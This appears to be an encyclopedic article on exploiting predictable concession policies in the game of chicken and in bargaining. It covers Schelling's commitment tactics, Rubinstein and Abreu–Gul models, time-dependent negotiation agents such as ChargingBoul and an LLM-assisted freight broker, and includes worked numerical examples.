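# Exploiting predictable concessions in bargaining and games of chicken

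## Chicken, bargaining and concession policies

If an agent in a negotiation or standoff concedes by a fixed rule, the other party can work out the rule and act to trigger the concession. Examples of such rules are cutting the price by a tenth after every refusal and swerving whenever the other driver keeps coming. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s with house buyers, trade unions and governments in mind, and computer scientists later studied it in software agents that learn from experience. Most of the analysis uses two models, the game of chicken and bargaining over a surplus.

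### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each prefers to go straight if the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model animals contesting a resource, while political scientists use it to model crises between states. The payoffs below come from Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, which reports computer experiments on learning programs. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, and the second is driver B's.

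| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Swerving is the best response to a driver who goes straight, since it yields 1.5 rather than 1, and going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, since it yields 3.5 rather than 3. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so the game has two in which neither driver randomises. In one, A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other they switch roles. Mutual swerving yields the largest total payoff, 6, but it is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 0.5 by going straight instead. Each driver prefers a different equilibrium, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one they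 will play.

In another equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Suppose A expects B to swerve with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 3p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 1.5p, from swerving, and 3.5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2.5p, from going straight. The two are equal at p = 1/2. If each driver swerves half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each expects 2.25. This is less than the 3 each would get if both always swerved, mainly because they crash in a quarter of their encounters.

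By the same calculation, A does better to go straight against a driver who tends to yield once A puts the probability of a swerve above 1/2. The threshold is that low because the crash in this table is mild, only half a point worse than swerving alone. If the crash payoff is c, the threshold is (1.5 − c)/(2 − c). At c = −8 it is 0.95, so A would need to be nearly sure of the swerve before going straight made sense. How readily a predictable driver invites pressure therefore depends a good deal on how bad the crash is.

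A driver's security level is the payoff they can guarantee themselves whatever the other driver does. Always swerving guarantees 1.5, going straight guarantees only 1, and no mixture of the two guarantees more than 1.5. Littman and Stone point out that playing safe is not an equilibrium, because if both drivers swerve, each would do better by going straight.

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy to which the other then best responds. In this game it is 3.5. If A commits to going straight, B's best response is to swerve, which gives B its security level of 1.5. Compared with mutual swerving, A gains half a point and B loses a point and a half. Committing to a mixture does not help A. If A swerves with some probability below 1/2, B still swerves, but A gets less than 3.5 whenever it swerves too. If the probability is above 1/2, B goes straight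 and A gets at most 1.5.

### Giving up the ability to swerve

All this assumes that A can commit and that B knows it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a party might do this. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short later recollection, he traces the idea to reviews of the founding book of game theory that he read in graduate school (he had not read the book itself). Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him examples.

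In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) tried to explain why bargaining ends at all. Any price between the least a seller would take and the most a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. So at any such price, at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. Schelling argued that a party concedes because it thinks the other will not. One party therefore settles the bargain by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up its own freedom to concede.

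His main example is a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller that he has done so. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he has a real incentive to refuse it and is not bluffing. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has no better option than to accept.

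Chicken is the simplest case of the same logic. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. In a more dramatic version, described in the New Statesman, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schelling borrowed a legal term for this, the "last clear chance", meaning the final point at which one party can still prevent an accident and the other cannot. The committed driver leaves that chance to the other driver. Schelling's 1966 chapter on nuclear deterrence, *The Art of Commitment*, makes the same point with an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the enemy may keep advancing in the belief that the army will eventually retreat across it. Once the bridge is burned, the enemy has to decide what to do about troops who can only fight.

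A negotiator with full authority to strike the best deal available may do worse than one with rigid instructions, because the other side knows that the first can give in. Schelling's example is the American executive branch, whose negotiating partners may hold out if they believe it would rather concede than break off talks. They have no reason to believe this when Congress has fixed the position by law and will not sit again in time to change it. Union leaders who stir up their members over a $2 wage claim get a similar advantage, since management can see that they would lose their posts if they came back with $1.60.

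Schelling openly acknowledged the tactic's weak points. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment that the other side never learns of only limits the options of the party that made it. Both sides can also use the tactic. If the buyer commits to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000 in binding letters that cross in the post, there is no sale. The 1956 essay thus already showed the danger of a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does.

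### Bargaining over a surplus

Chicken allows only two actions, but in bargaining a party can concede by degrees. The usual model has two players divide a surplus of size 1. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they switch roles. Delay lowers the players' payoffs. In the most common version, a share received one round later is worth d times as much, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for both players.

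Let x be the share that a proposer can expect. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. She will accept dx and nothing less. The proposer therefore offers exactly dx and keeps the rest, so that x = 1 − dx, and

x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder gets d/(1 + d), and the two players agree at once. At d = 0.5 the split is two thirds to one third. At d = 0.9 it is about 0.53 to 0.47, and the first proposer's advantage disappears as d approaches 1. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that this is the only equilibrium split and extends the formula to players who differ in patience. With discount factors d₁ and d₂, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A less patient player gets a smaller share, even when both sides know everything about each other. If the proposer's factor is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.8, the proposer gets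 about 0.71. If the factors are swapped, the proposer gets about 0.36.

The result depends on a strong notion of rationality. Ray shows that any division can be a Nash equilibrium. If each player always demands her share of that division and refuses anything less, each strategy is a best response to the other. Rubinstein's analysis excludes such pairs by requiring subgame perfection, which means that strategies must remain best responses after every possible course of events, including offers the players never expect to see. A player who insists on 0.6 and is offered just below it would do better to accept, because 0.6 in the next round is worth less to her than the offer is today. Her threat to refuse is therefore empty unless she really is an obstinate type, a player that makes one demand and never accepts less, or has found one of Schelling's devices for binding herself.

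Rubinstein's split is also fragile. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, a set of slides on reputation in bargaining, objects that it changes with the order of offers. If the first player makes two offers in a row for every one by the second, the argument above gives the first player a share of (1 + d)/(1 + d + d²), which approaches two thirds as d approaches 1, compared with one half under strict alternation. The split changes more when players instead pay a fixed cost for each round, a case Rubinstein also treated. The first proposer then takes the whole surplus if his cost is even slightly lower than the other player's.

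Commitment can reverse the split. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round. Each commitment lasts only for that round and carries a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks toward zero, the second mover gets 1/(1 + d) and the first gets d/(1 + d), the reverse of Rubinstein's outcome. The formula is therefore a useful benchmark for what patient and fully informed players would agree on under one set of rules, but a poor forecast of what a negotiator will get when either side can commit to a share.

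### Concession policies and exploitability

A concession policy is a rule for when an agent gives way, how far, and in response to what. Examples include "always swerve" and "accept any share of at least d/(1 + d)", which is the responder's policy in Rubinstein's model. The proposer in that model knows the responder's policy and offers her exactly the minimum, but she loses nothing by his knowing it, because the minimum equals what she could get by refusing. By contrast, if a responder accepts any share of at least 0.2, a proposer who knows this keeps 0.8.

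Exploitability is the amount that a counterpart who knows the policy can gain over a stated reference outcome, such as mutual swerving or an equal split, at the policy holder's expense. The policy of accepting 0.2 has an exploitability of 0.3 relative to an equal split. In chicken, "always swerve" has an exploitability of 0.5 relative to mutual swerving, though the holder loses 1.5.

Whether a counterpart gains from exploiting predictable concessions depends on the outcome used for comparison. Suppose a driver swerves with probability q, independently each time. A counterpart that knows q does best by going straight whenever q exceeds 1/2, with an expected payoff of 1 + 2.5q. This is always more than the 2.25 expected in the mixed equilibrium, but it exceeds the 3 from mutual swerving only when q is above 0.8. At q = 0.7, the counterpart still does best by going straight and expects 2.75,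 while the yielding driver expects 1.35. Both would have done better if both had swerved. A predictable policy of concession can therefore lead a counterpart to apply pressure that leaves even the counterpart worse off than mutual cooperation would.

At the other extreme, a driver who always goes straight can't be exploited, because the counterpart's best reply earns 1.5, but two such drivers crash every time.

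A policy can be predictable without being exploitable. Littman and Stone built a program called Godfather for repeated two-player games. In chicken, it swerves in the first round and then copies its counterpart's previous move. A counterpart that knows this can score 3.5 once by going straight, but if it keeps going straight it gets 1 in every later round, and if it alternates it averages 2.5. Swerving every time scores 3 a round, so it is the best reply over a long series. Godfather's punishment also lowers its own score against a driver who never swerves, because it goes straight too and gets 1 a round when swerving would have given it 1.5.

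In the simplest case, the counterpart knows the policy because the agent announces it or publishes the instructions or code that contain it. Schelling's negotiators want their instructions to be visible because those instructions forbid concessions. If an agent's instructions permit concessions, the counterpart can learn from this disclosure how long to hold out.

More often the counterpart infers the policy from behaviour. Schelling observed that a concession both moves a party toward its opponent's position and changes the opponent's estimate of how firm that party is. Littman and Stone note that in repeated chicken, likewise, a player who sees the other swerve consistently has a reason to start going straight. How much evidence the player needs depends again on how bad the crash would be. If a counterpart begins by treating every swerving rate as equally likely, then after n swerves in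 a row it should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). One swerve is enough to pass the threshold of 1/2 in the table above, while passing the threshold of 0.95 for the deadlier crash takes nineteen.

Finally, the concession policy may itself be a learning process. Littman and Stone's example is Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and mostly picks the better one. They call such a program a follower, since it adapts to its opponent as though its own behaviour had no effect on that opponent. A follower will predictably learn to swerve against an opponent that never does, even though it has no fixed rule about swerving for anyone to discover. Related questions arise for the broad family of no-regret learners, whose average payoff ends up at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight.

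Littman and Stone tested this with a program called Bully, which always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff if the other side best responds. In chicken, that means going straight every round. Over the last 5,000 rounds of 30,000-round matches, Bully averaged 3.375 against the simpler of their two Q-learners, slightly below the 3.5 it got when the learner swerved. The learner's random exploration would explain the gap. It chose at random a tenth of the time, so it went straight in about one round in twenty, which left Bully with 1, and 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. Bully needed no information about the learner's current estimates. Littman and Stone conclude that chicken rewards a player for acting stupid, and that two clever players who both see this will each try to put off learning for longer than the other.

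## How a known concession schedule is exploited

Negotiators usually move toward a price in steps, and many software agents use a formula to set the size of each step. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) proposed the formulas that much later work builds on in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*. Their test case was British Telecom's process for quoting customers for new networks, in which agents for the sales, design, legal and other departments bargained over the price, timing and quality of the services they needed from one another. According to *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains*, their time-dependent tactics are among the best-known concession strategies, and leading entrants in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition concede in a similar way.

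### Conceding by the clock

An agent that uses a time-dependent tactic starts with an opening offer, a deadline T and a reserve price, which is the worst price it will accept. By time t it has conceded this share of the distance between the opening offer and the reserve price:

(t/T)^(1/b)

The number b determines how the agent's concessions are spread over time. At b = 1, the agent concedes by the same amount every round. When b is below 1, it stays near its opening offer until shortly before the deadline, a pattern that negotiation researchers call Boulware. When b is above 1, it gives up most of the range early and is usually called a conceder. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with b = 0.5 has conceded 25 per cent of the range, one with b = 1 has conceded 50 per cent, and one with b = 2 has conceded about 71 per cent.

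The same curve normally determines what the agent accepts. *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2016) describes a common rule under which an agent accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as the one it would make in the next round. A counterpart who knows the curve therefore knows both the next asking price and the lowest bid that would succeed now. One remedy is to accept poor offers only with a set probability, so that a counterpart who bids greedily risks losing the deal.

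In a companion paper, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings prove that two such agents always agree on a single issue if they have the same deadline and their acceptable ranges overlap, because each concedes all the way to its reserve price by the deadline. A counterpart who knows the tactic can rely on this concession, and the formula does not depend on anything the counterpart does. Sierra and colleagues assumed that the counterpart would not know the tactic. They list a negotiator's method of making offers among the things that negotiators try to hide from each other.

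### A worked schedule

Suppose a seller opens at 100, has a reserve price of 60 and allows ten rounds. After t rounds the price is 100 − 40(t/10)^(1/b), where a larger b means the seller concedes earlier. The buyer values the good at 110, and each round of delay multiplies his gain from buying by 0.9. Buying after t rounds is therefore worth 0.9^t × (110 − price) to him. If he knows b, he can calculate this for every round before the bargaining starts and wait for the best one.

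With b = 1, the price falls by 4 a round and the buyer does best by accepting in round 7, when it is 72. That is worth 18.18 to him, compared with 18.07 one round earlier and 18.08 one round later. With b = 2, he accepts in round 3, at a price of about 78. With b = 0.5, the seller looks toughest, but the buyer waits until round 10 and pays 60, the lowest price the seller would accept.

The size of the next price cut explains these results. Waiting one more round reduces the buyer's gain from buying by a tenth, so it is worthwhile only if the next cut is larger than a ninth of his current surplus (his value minus the price). The linear seller's cuts stay at 4 while that surplus grows. At round 7 a ninth of the surplus is 4.2, so the buyer stops waiting. The early conceder's cuts shrink from 12.6 in the first round to 3.4 in the fourth, which gives the buyer even less reason to wait. The late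 conceder's cuts grow from 0.4 in the first round to 7.6 in the last, so the buyer gains most from waiting in the final rounds.

Late conceding can work very well against a buyer who doesn't know the schedule. If he looks only one round ahead, buying at 100 is worth 10 to him and waiting for 99.60 is worth 9.36, so he pays the opening price. Looking one round ahead leads to the right choice against the other two sellers, because their cuts never grow. Those two sellers therefore lose nothing further when the buyer knows the full schedule, but the late conceder loses 40.

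The buyer gains much less than the seller loses. Waiting for a price of 60 raises his payoff in present terms from 10 to 17.43, a gain of 7.43. The good is worth 50 more to him than the seller's reserve price, and ten rounds of delay destroy almost two thirds of that surplus.

The buyer's patience changes both the price and the ranking of the three sellers. The table shows the price an informed buyer pays and the round in which he accepts.

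| Buyer's discount factor | Late (b = 0.5) | Linear (b = 1) | Early (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100, at once | 92, round 2 | 87, round 1 |
| 0.9 | 60, round 10 | 72, round 7 | 78, round 3 |
| 0.95 | 60, round 10 | 60, round 10 | 64, round 8 |

Against an impatient buyer, the seller who concedes late gets the highest price, even though the buyer knows the concession schedule. The buyer pays 100 at once if his discount factor is just below 0.851, but waits for 60 if it is just above. A seller who plans to concede late therefore needs a good estimate of the buyer's patience, since a small error can reduce the price from 100 to 60.

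The width of the range also matters. Sierra and colleagues note that Boulware tactics assume a narrow range, so the last offer differs little from the first. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the late conceder would sell at 100 immediately if its reserve price were above about 81, because the final cut would be too small to be worth waiting for.

Sierra and colleagues suggest imitation as protection against exploitation. Under their relative tit-for-tat tactic, an agent matches its counterpart's last concession in percentage terms. If the seller's old price was 10 per cent above its new one, an imitating buyer raises its bid by 10 per cent. If the seller doesn't lower its price, the buyer doesn't raise its bid, so the seller can't win concessions just by waiting.

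But a seller can exploit an imitating buyer by opening with a higher demand, provided that the buyer's first bid doesn't respond to it. The algebra in Sierra and colleagues' paper implies that the product of the two sides' latest offers stays constant, so they meet at the square root of the product of their opening offers. If the seller opens at 100 and the buyer at 49, they meet at 70. If the seller opens at 144 and the buyer still opens at 49, they meet at 84. Sierra and colleagues add that a few random opening offers are enough to find out whether an opponent is playing tit-for-tat.

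### Sellers who cannot promise to stop cutting

The seller in the example has committed to a schedule of price cuts. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller who can choose each new price freely has a similar problem. He considered a monopolist that sells a durable good, such as land, to buyers who value it differently and cannot resell it. Once the keenest buyers have paid a high price, the monopolist gains by cutting the price for the rest. The keenest buyers foresee this cut and wait for it, unless the first price is close to the later one.

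The same reasoning applies to a single buyer whose value the seller doesn't know. Suppose the good costs the seller 60, and the buyer values it at 110 with probability 0.3 and at 70 otherwise. Both have a discount factor of 0.9 per round. A seller who could commit to one price forever would ask just under 110 and expect a profit of about 0.3 × 50 = 15.

Without that commitment, the seller will cut the price to 70 after a refusal, because only a buyer with the lower value should have refused. The high-value buyer knows that he could buy at 70 in the next round for a surplus of 40, worth 36 now, so he refuses any first price above 74. The seller therefore asks 74 and then 70, and expects a profit of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 10.5. If the rounds are shorter, so that the discount factor is 0.99, the first price drops to 70.40 and the expected profit to 10.05, compared with 10 from asking 70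 at the start. Faster offers thus remove nearly all of the seller's power over the price, even though the seller still doesn't know the buyer's value.

Coase's argument holds only if buyers look ahead. If every buyer bought as soon as the price fell below his value, a seller could start very high and come down slowly, collecting nearly the full value from each. The bargaining must also have no fixed end, because with a known last round the seller could keep the price high until then. The argument also fails if the seller can credibly promise not to cut the price, which Schelling's self-binding devices make possible.

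Pei describes a related result for bargaining in which either player may be an obstinate type. When players can make offers very quickly one after another, a player who reveals that she is flexible gets about what she would have got by conceding.

### Inferring the schedule from offers

A buyer who doesn't know the schedule has to work it out from the seller's offers, which researchers call opponent modelling. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) surveys the methods. It also repeats a point from earlier work that users want agents whose results they can predict, so an agent should ideally be predictable to its own user but not to its adversary.

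A buyer can fit the curve of a time-dependent tactic by hand. Suppose the seller's first three prices are 100, 99.60 and 98.40. The total concession was 0.4 after one round and 1.6 after two, four times as much. The formula implies that doubling the time multiplies the concession by 2^(1/b), so 1/b must be 2 and b is 0.5. If the buyer knows that there are ten rounds, it can work out that the total concession will be 0.4 × 10² = 40 and the reserve price is 60, even though the seller has so far conceded less than 2 per cent of its opening price.

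This works less well when the buyer doesn't know the deadline, because the formula fits a short negotiation with a small range as well as a long one with a large range. The buyer can still forecast each coming price, but not where the cuts will stop.

Rounding causes more trouble. If the same seller rounds to whole numbers, its prices are 100, 100, 98, 96 and 94. A buyer who fits the curve to the total concessions after rounds 2 and 4, which are 2 and 6, estimates a reserve price of about 74 instead of 60. A late conceder moves so little in its first offers that small disturbances can hide the pattern. Adding such disturbances deliberately makes the agent harder to predict without changing its average concession by much.

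Most negotiations between software agents cover several issues, such as price, delivery date and quality. The counterpart then also has to estimate how much weight the agent gives each issue, since a concession on a minor one reveals little about the agent's limit. It can do this with Bayesian estimation, which starts with several hypotheses about the weights and raises the probability of those that fit the agent's bids.

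Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about the delivery date. The seller then offers faster delivery and leaves the price unchanged. If a price-minded seller would do this 60 per cent of the time and a date-minded seller 20 per cent of the time, the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller is price-minded should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A second such offer raises it to 0.9, if each type makes its offers independently.

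Hindriks and Tykhonov used Bayesian learning to estimate an opponent's priorities in 2008, as Nguyen, Wang and Bras recount in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026). Their agent then searched the offers worth a chosen amount to itself for one that left no further gain available to both sides. Such an estimate can therefore help both parties, but a counterpart can also use one to find which demands the agent will give up most easily. Language models, however, can infer a counterpart's preferences and then fail to use them.

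A third method is to try to recognise the opponent's whole strategy from a known set. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, chose ten strategies: a random one, a plain Boulware tactic and eight finalists from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Their detector used a form of tit-for-tat to negotiate against each strategy in four settings, with 100 rounds per negotiation. They then trained a neural network to identify the opponent's strategy from the sequence of bids, where random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

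When the detector knew that the opponent's preferences came from a fixed set, but not which member of the set applied, its average accuracy was 39 per cent after 20 rounds, 61.7 per cent after 60, 66.6 per cent after 80 and 91.9 per cent after all 100. Li and colleagues suspect that accuracy jumped late because most of the finalists bargain hard, which makes their last few bids the most informative.

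By then no time is left to use the detector's result in the same negotiation, so it would only help in a later one with the same opponent. Tough strategies therefore have some protection in a single encounter, but they lose it against a counterpart that can keep records across encounters, as a company that buys from the same supplier every week could.

Accuracy also depended on the setting. The smallest setting had only 18 possible agreements, so when a strategy made 100 bids, most of them had to be repeats, and even a steady conceder was hard to tell from an obstinate opponent. When Li and colleagues trained the detector in one setting and tested it in another, its accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from 39.7 to 72.1 per cent. They didn't test how much a detector could gain by recognizing its opponent's strategy. They also left open how well the method would work against an unfamiliar strategy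 or an opponent that tries to hide its strategy.

### ChargingBoul and the stubborn opponent

In the 2022 competition, each pair of agents met in a series of 50 timed negotiations. ChargingBoul, one of the entrants, used what it inferred from one negotiation to set its concessions in the next. It sorted opponents into three classes according to their bids in the previous negotiation (Shymanski, 2025, *ChargingBoul*).

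ChargingBoul first divides the opponent's bids into an earlier and a later half and counts the different bids in each. If the later half contains more, the program adds one to an index and repeats the procedure on that half. It labels an opponent Boulwarish if the index reaches 5 or more, which means that the later half contained more different bids in at least five successive divisions, the fifth of which isolates the last 1/32 of the negotiation. It sorts the remaining opponents with a similar index, which measures how long the average value of their bids to ChargingBoul kept rising. Those with a low score are labeled Hardliners, and the others Conceders.

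ChargingBoul itself concedes late. Its target normally falls from 1, the value of its best possible agreement, to 0.5, mostly near the end. It picks bids at random from a band around the target, partly to make its strategy harder to detect. Against a Boulwarish opponent, it tries to concede as late as the opponent did last time. Shymanski explains that this prevents the opponent from exploiting an early concession.

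In the final phase, however, ChargingBoul makes a concession to Boulwarish opponents that it doesn't make to others. Against an opponent with an index of 5, this phase begins with about 3 per cent of the time left. ChargingBoul then lowers the end point of its target from 0.5 to 0.3. Under its formula, the target immediately drops from about 0.57 to 0.40, then keeps falling to 0.30. ChargingBoul may also offer the opponent's best bid back if that bid is worth more than 0.3 to ChargingBoul and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent.

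ChargingBoul therefore concedes most to opponents that wait and then move, and least to those that hardly move at all. If the two sides' values always add up to 1, a Boulwarish opponent that holds out to the last moment can get 0.7 instead of 0.5. A Hardliner gets no such concession, because ChargingBoul's target still ends at 0.5. Against a Conceder the target ends at 0.4, which is slightly more generous.

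An opponent that knew the rule could also get itself classed as Boulwarish, which would make ChargingBoul lower its target if the next negotiation went to the end. The first index counts different bids but ignores how much they concede, so the opponent could repeat one demand until the last 1/32 of a negotiation and then send many slightly different bids, all nearly as good for itself. Shymanski reports no test against such an opponent.

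Shymanski's reason for refusing late concessions to Hardliners is that they succeed only by exploiting opponents that concede, so a failed negotiation hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul over a whole tournament. This argument depends on ChargingBoul doing well in its other negotiations. A buyer with a single supplier can't make up for a failed deal elsewhere, so refusing a Hardliner might hurt the buyer more than the supplier.

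ChargingBoul's results were good, but they are weak evidence about this part of its design. It came second in 2022 with an average of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. After another team fixed a bug in its agent, the organisers reran the tournament, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when the agents played without their learning mechanisms, which suggests that its ordinary late concession curve accounts for much of its success. When other researchers later tested it against a different field that included notable past agents, it came tenth with 0.62.

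### A freight broker with a fixed formula

New designs still use formulas of this kind. The agent that Nguyen and colleagues propose works for a freight broker, which hires carriers to move goods for shippers and wants to pay them as little as possible. Its offers start near a minimum rate and rise toward a target rate along the curve (t/T)^(1/b). A language model may word the messages, but the formula alone sets the price, so a carrier can't change the rate by arguing with the agent or by slipping instructions to the language model.

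The agent sets b to 3 divided by the spread, which is the gap between the minimum and the target as a percentage of the minimum. With a spread of 1 per cent, b is 3 and the agent concedes early, since there is little money to save and the broker wants the load covered. With a spread of 3 per cent it concedes linearly, and with wider spreads it holds back.

The broker's pricing system may change the target during a negotiation, and the plain formula could then produce an offer below the previous one. Suppose the minimum is $1,000 and the target is $1,030, so b is 1 and the offer after five of ten rounds is $1,015. If the target then drops to $1,020, b becomes 1.5 and the formula gives $1,014.23 for round 6. A carrier would probably take the reduction as bad faith.

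To avoid this, the agent finds the first round on the new curve whose offer is at least $1,015. This is round 7, so it offers $1,015.77 and continues from there. If the new target is below what it has already offered, it repeats its last offer. Nguyen and colleagues call the method anchor-and-resume and prove that it never lowers an offer, however often the target changes.

Tests of the agent covered 115,125 simulated negotiations, including the runs with competing strategies. In the main test, the agent saved 0.690 of the range between the minimum and maximum rates, almost the same as the 0.691 saved with a plain linear schedule. It reached agreement slightly less often, in 65.1 per cent of cases against 68.4 per cent, but never withdrew an offer. A 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices saved less than the formula did and lowered its offer an average of 2.64 times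 per negotiation.

The carriers in these simulations followed set personas. Some used language models to make their own offers, but Nguyen and colleagues describe none that learned the broker's rule. Even so, holding back seems to have helped the carrier. The agent saved 81 per cent of the range against a cooperative carrier that conceded steadily, but only 67 per cent against one that barely moved until round 7 and then gave way quickly. Both carriers reached a deal every time, so the stalling carrier got 33 per cent of the range and the cooperative one got 19. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because in the language-model versions the stalling carrier also opened with a much higher demand.

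A broker that used a generous form of tit-for-tat did worse against the stalling carrier, saving 61 per cent. But outright refusal didn't help carriers. The simulated hardliner walked out at round 8 unless the broker had covered 60 per cent of the range, and it reached a deal in only 4.6 per cent of cases against the formula. The target was normally the midpoint of the range, so the agent was rarely allowed to go that far.

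A carrier that worked out the formula could do better than any of these personas. Because the agent promises never to lower an offer, the carrier can wait without risking a worse one. It can also infer the spread from how the early offers move. If they rise quickly, the spread is narrow and little more is to come. An agent that hardly moves at first has a wide spread and will make its largest increases at the end, so an informed carrier has reason to wait when the agent seems firm.

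How far a carrier could use this in a real market depends on competition, which the simulations leave out. A broker that can give the load to someone else may do so before the late increases come. Sierra and colleagues accounted for this with a second family of tactics, in which an agent is under less pressure to concede when it is negotiating with more parties at once.

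## Reputation for refusing to concede

A buyer gains by working out a seller's schedule, but a negotiator can also gain from the other side's uncertainty. If a counterpart thinks an agent might never accept less than its demand, the agent may get that demand just by behaving as an obstinate player would. Schelling's negotiators had to bind themselves to get this advantage, but here it is enough that the counterpart thinks the agent might be bound.

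*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives the standard account of how a reputation for refusing to concede works. Two players divide a surplus of size 1, and each announces the share it demands. With a small probability z, a player is an obstinate type with a fixed demand. Otherwise it is flexible. A flexible player wants as much as it can get, as soon as possible, and will accept less if that leaves it better off. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. A player's discount rate r measures its impatience, so a share received after time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much to it as the same share now.

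A flexible player announces a demand that an obstinate type might make, because any other demand would show that it is flexible. If the two demands add up to more than 1, each flexible player can hold out or concede by accepting the other's demand. Proposing a compromise would reveal its flexibility, and when offers follow each other quickly, that is no better than conceding. The two sides are therefore in a war of attrition, a drawn-out game of chicken in which each wants the other to give way and both lose by waiting.

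### How fast each side gives way

Suppose the players demand a₁ and a₂. If player 2 concedes now, it gets 1 − a₁. If it waits for a short time h instead, the delay costs it r₂h(1 − a₁). But player 1 may concede during that time. Let λ₁ be the rate at which player 1 concedes, so that the chance of a concession in the interval is λ₁h. Player 2 would then get a₂ instead of 1 − a₁, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. Player 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the expected gain equals the cost, which gives

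λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

The same argument with the players swapped gives λ₂ = r₁(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1). Both must concede at exactly these rates. If player 1 conceded more slowly, a flexible player 2 would concede at once, and if player 1 conceded faster, player 2 would wait.

Player 1's concession rate depends on player 2's impatience, not its own, because an impatient opponent will keep waiting only if a concession is likely to come soon. The rate falls as player 1 demands more. A large demand leaves player 2 with little to lose by waiting, so even a small chance of a concession is enough to keep player 2 in the contest.

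Only flexible players ever concede. As time passes without a concession, each side therefore looks more likely to be obstinate, until no flexible types remain. If nobody concedes at the very start, the probability that player i is still holding out at time t is e^(−λᵢt). This falls to zᵢ, the probability that the player was obstinate from the beginning, at

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ.

Abreu and Gul show that both sides must run out of flexible types at the same moment. Suppose player 1's ran out first. A flexible player 2 would then know it was facing an obstinate opponent and would concede immediately. A flexible player 1 would foresee this and, rather than concede shortly beforehand, would wait for player 2 to concede, so player 1's flexible types could not have run out first.

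The two times usually differ but have to be made equal, so the player with the larger T concedes at the very start with positive probability. If that player doesn't concede then, the opponent has more reason to think it obstinate, and this higher reputation lets it catch up.

### A worked case

Let player 1 demand 0.6 and player 2 demand 0.7. Both have a discount rate of 0.1, and each is obstinate with probability 0.05. The demands exceed the surplus by 0.3, so

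λ₁ = 0.1 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.133 and λ₂ = 0.1 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.1.

Without a concession at the start, player 1's flexible types would all have conceded by T₁ = 22.5 and player 2's by T₂ = 30.0. Because player 2 is slower, it must concede at the start with some probability. Its reputation, the probability that it is obstinate, grows at a rate of 0.1 and must reach 1 at time 22.5, so it must start at e^(−2.25), or about 0.11. If player 2 concedes at the start with probability 0.53, a player 2 who doesn't concede is obstinate with probability 0.05/0.47, which is also about 0.11.

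A flexible player 1 gets 0.6 if player 2 concedes at once. Otherwise it expects 0.3, the same as it would get by conceding itself. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.53 × 0.6 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.46. A flexible player 2 that asks for 0.7 expects only 0.4, the same as it would have got by accepting player 1's demand at the start.

Player 2 would have done better by demanding less. If it demands 0.5 and is still obstinate with probability 0.05, it concedes at a rate of 0.5 and player 1 at only 0.4. Player 1 is now slower to concede, so it concedes at the start with probability 0.45, which raises player 2's expected payoff to about 0.45.

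Patience can also reverse the result. If player 2 keeps its demand of 0.7 but has a discount rate of 0.05, player 1's concession rate halves. Player 1 then has to concede at the start with probability 0.63.

In the original case, if player 2 does not concede immediately, half of the remaining contests end within about three units of time. The two sides never agree only if both are obstinate, which has a probability of 0.0025, so most of the loss comes from delay. If both players demanded 0.7, neither would concede at the start and each flexible player would expect 0.3, so waiting would use up about 0.4 of the surplus.

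### Which demand to imitate

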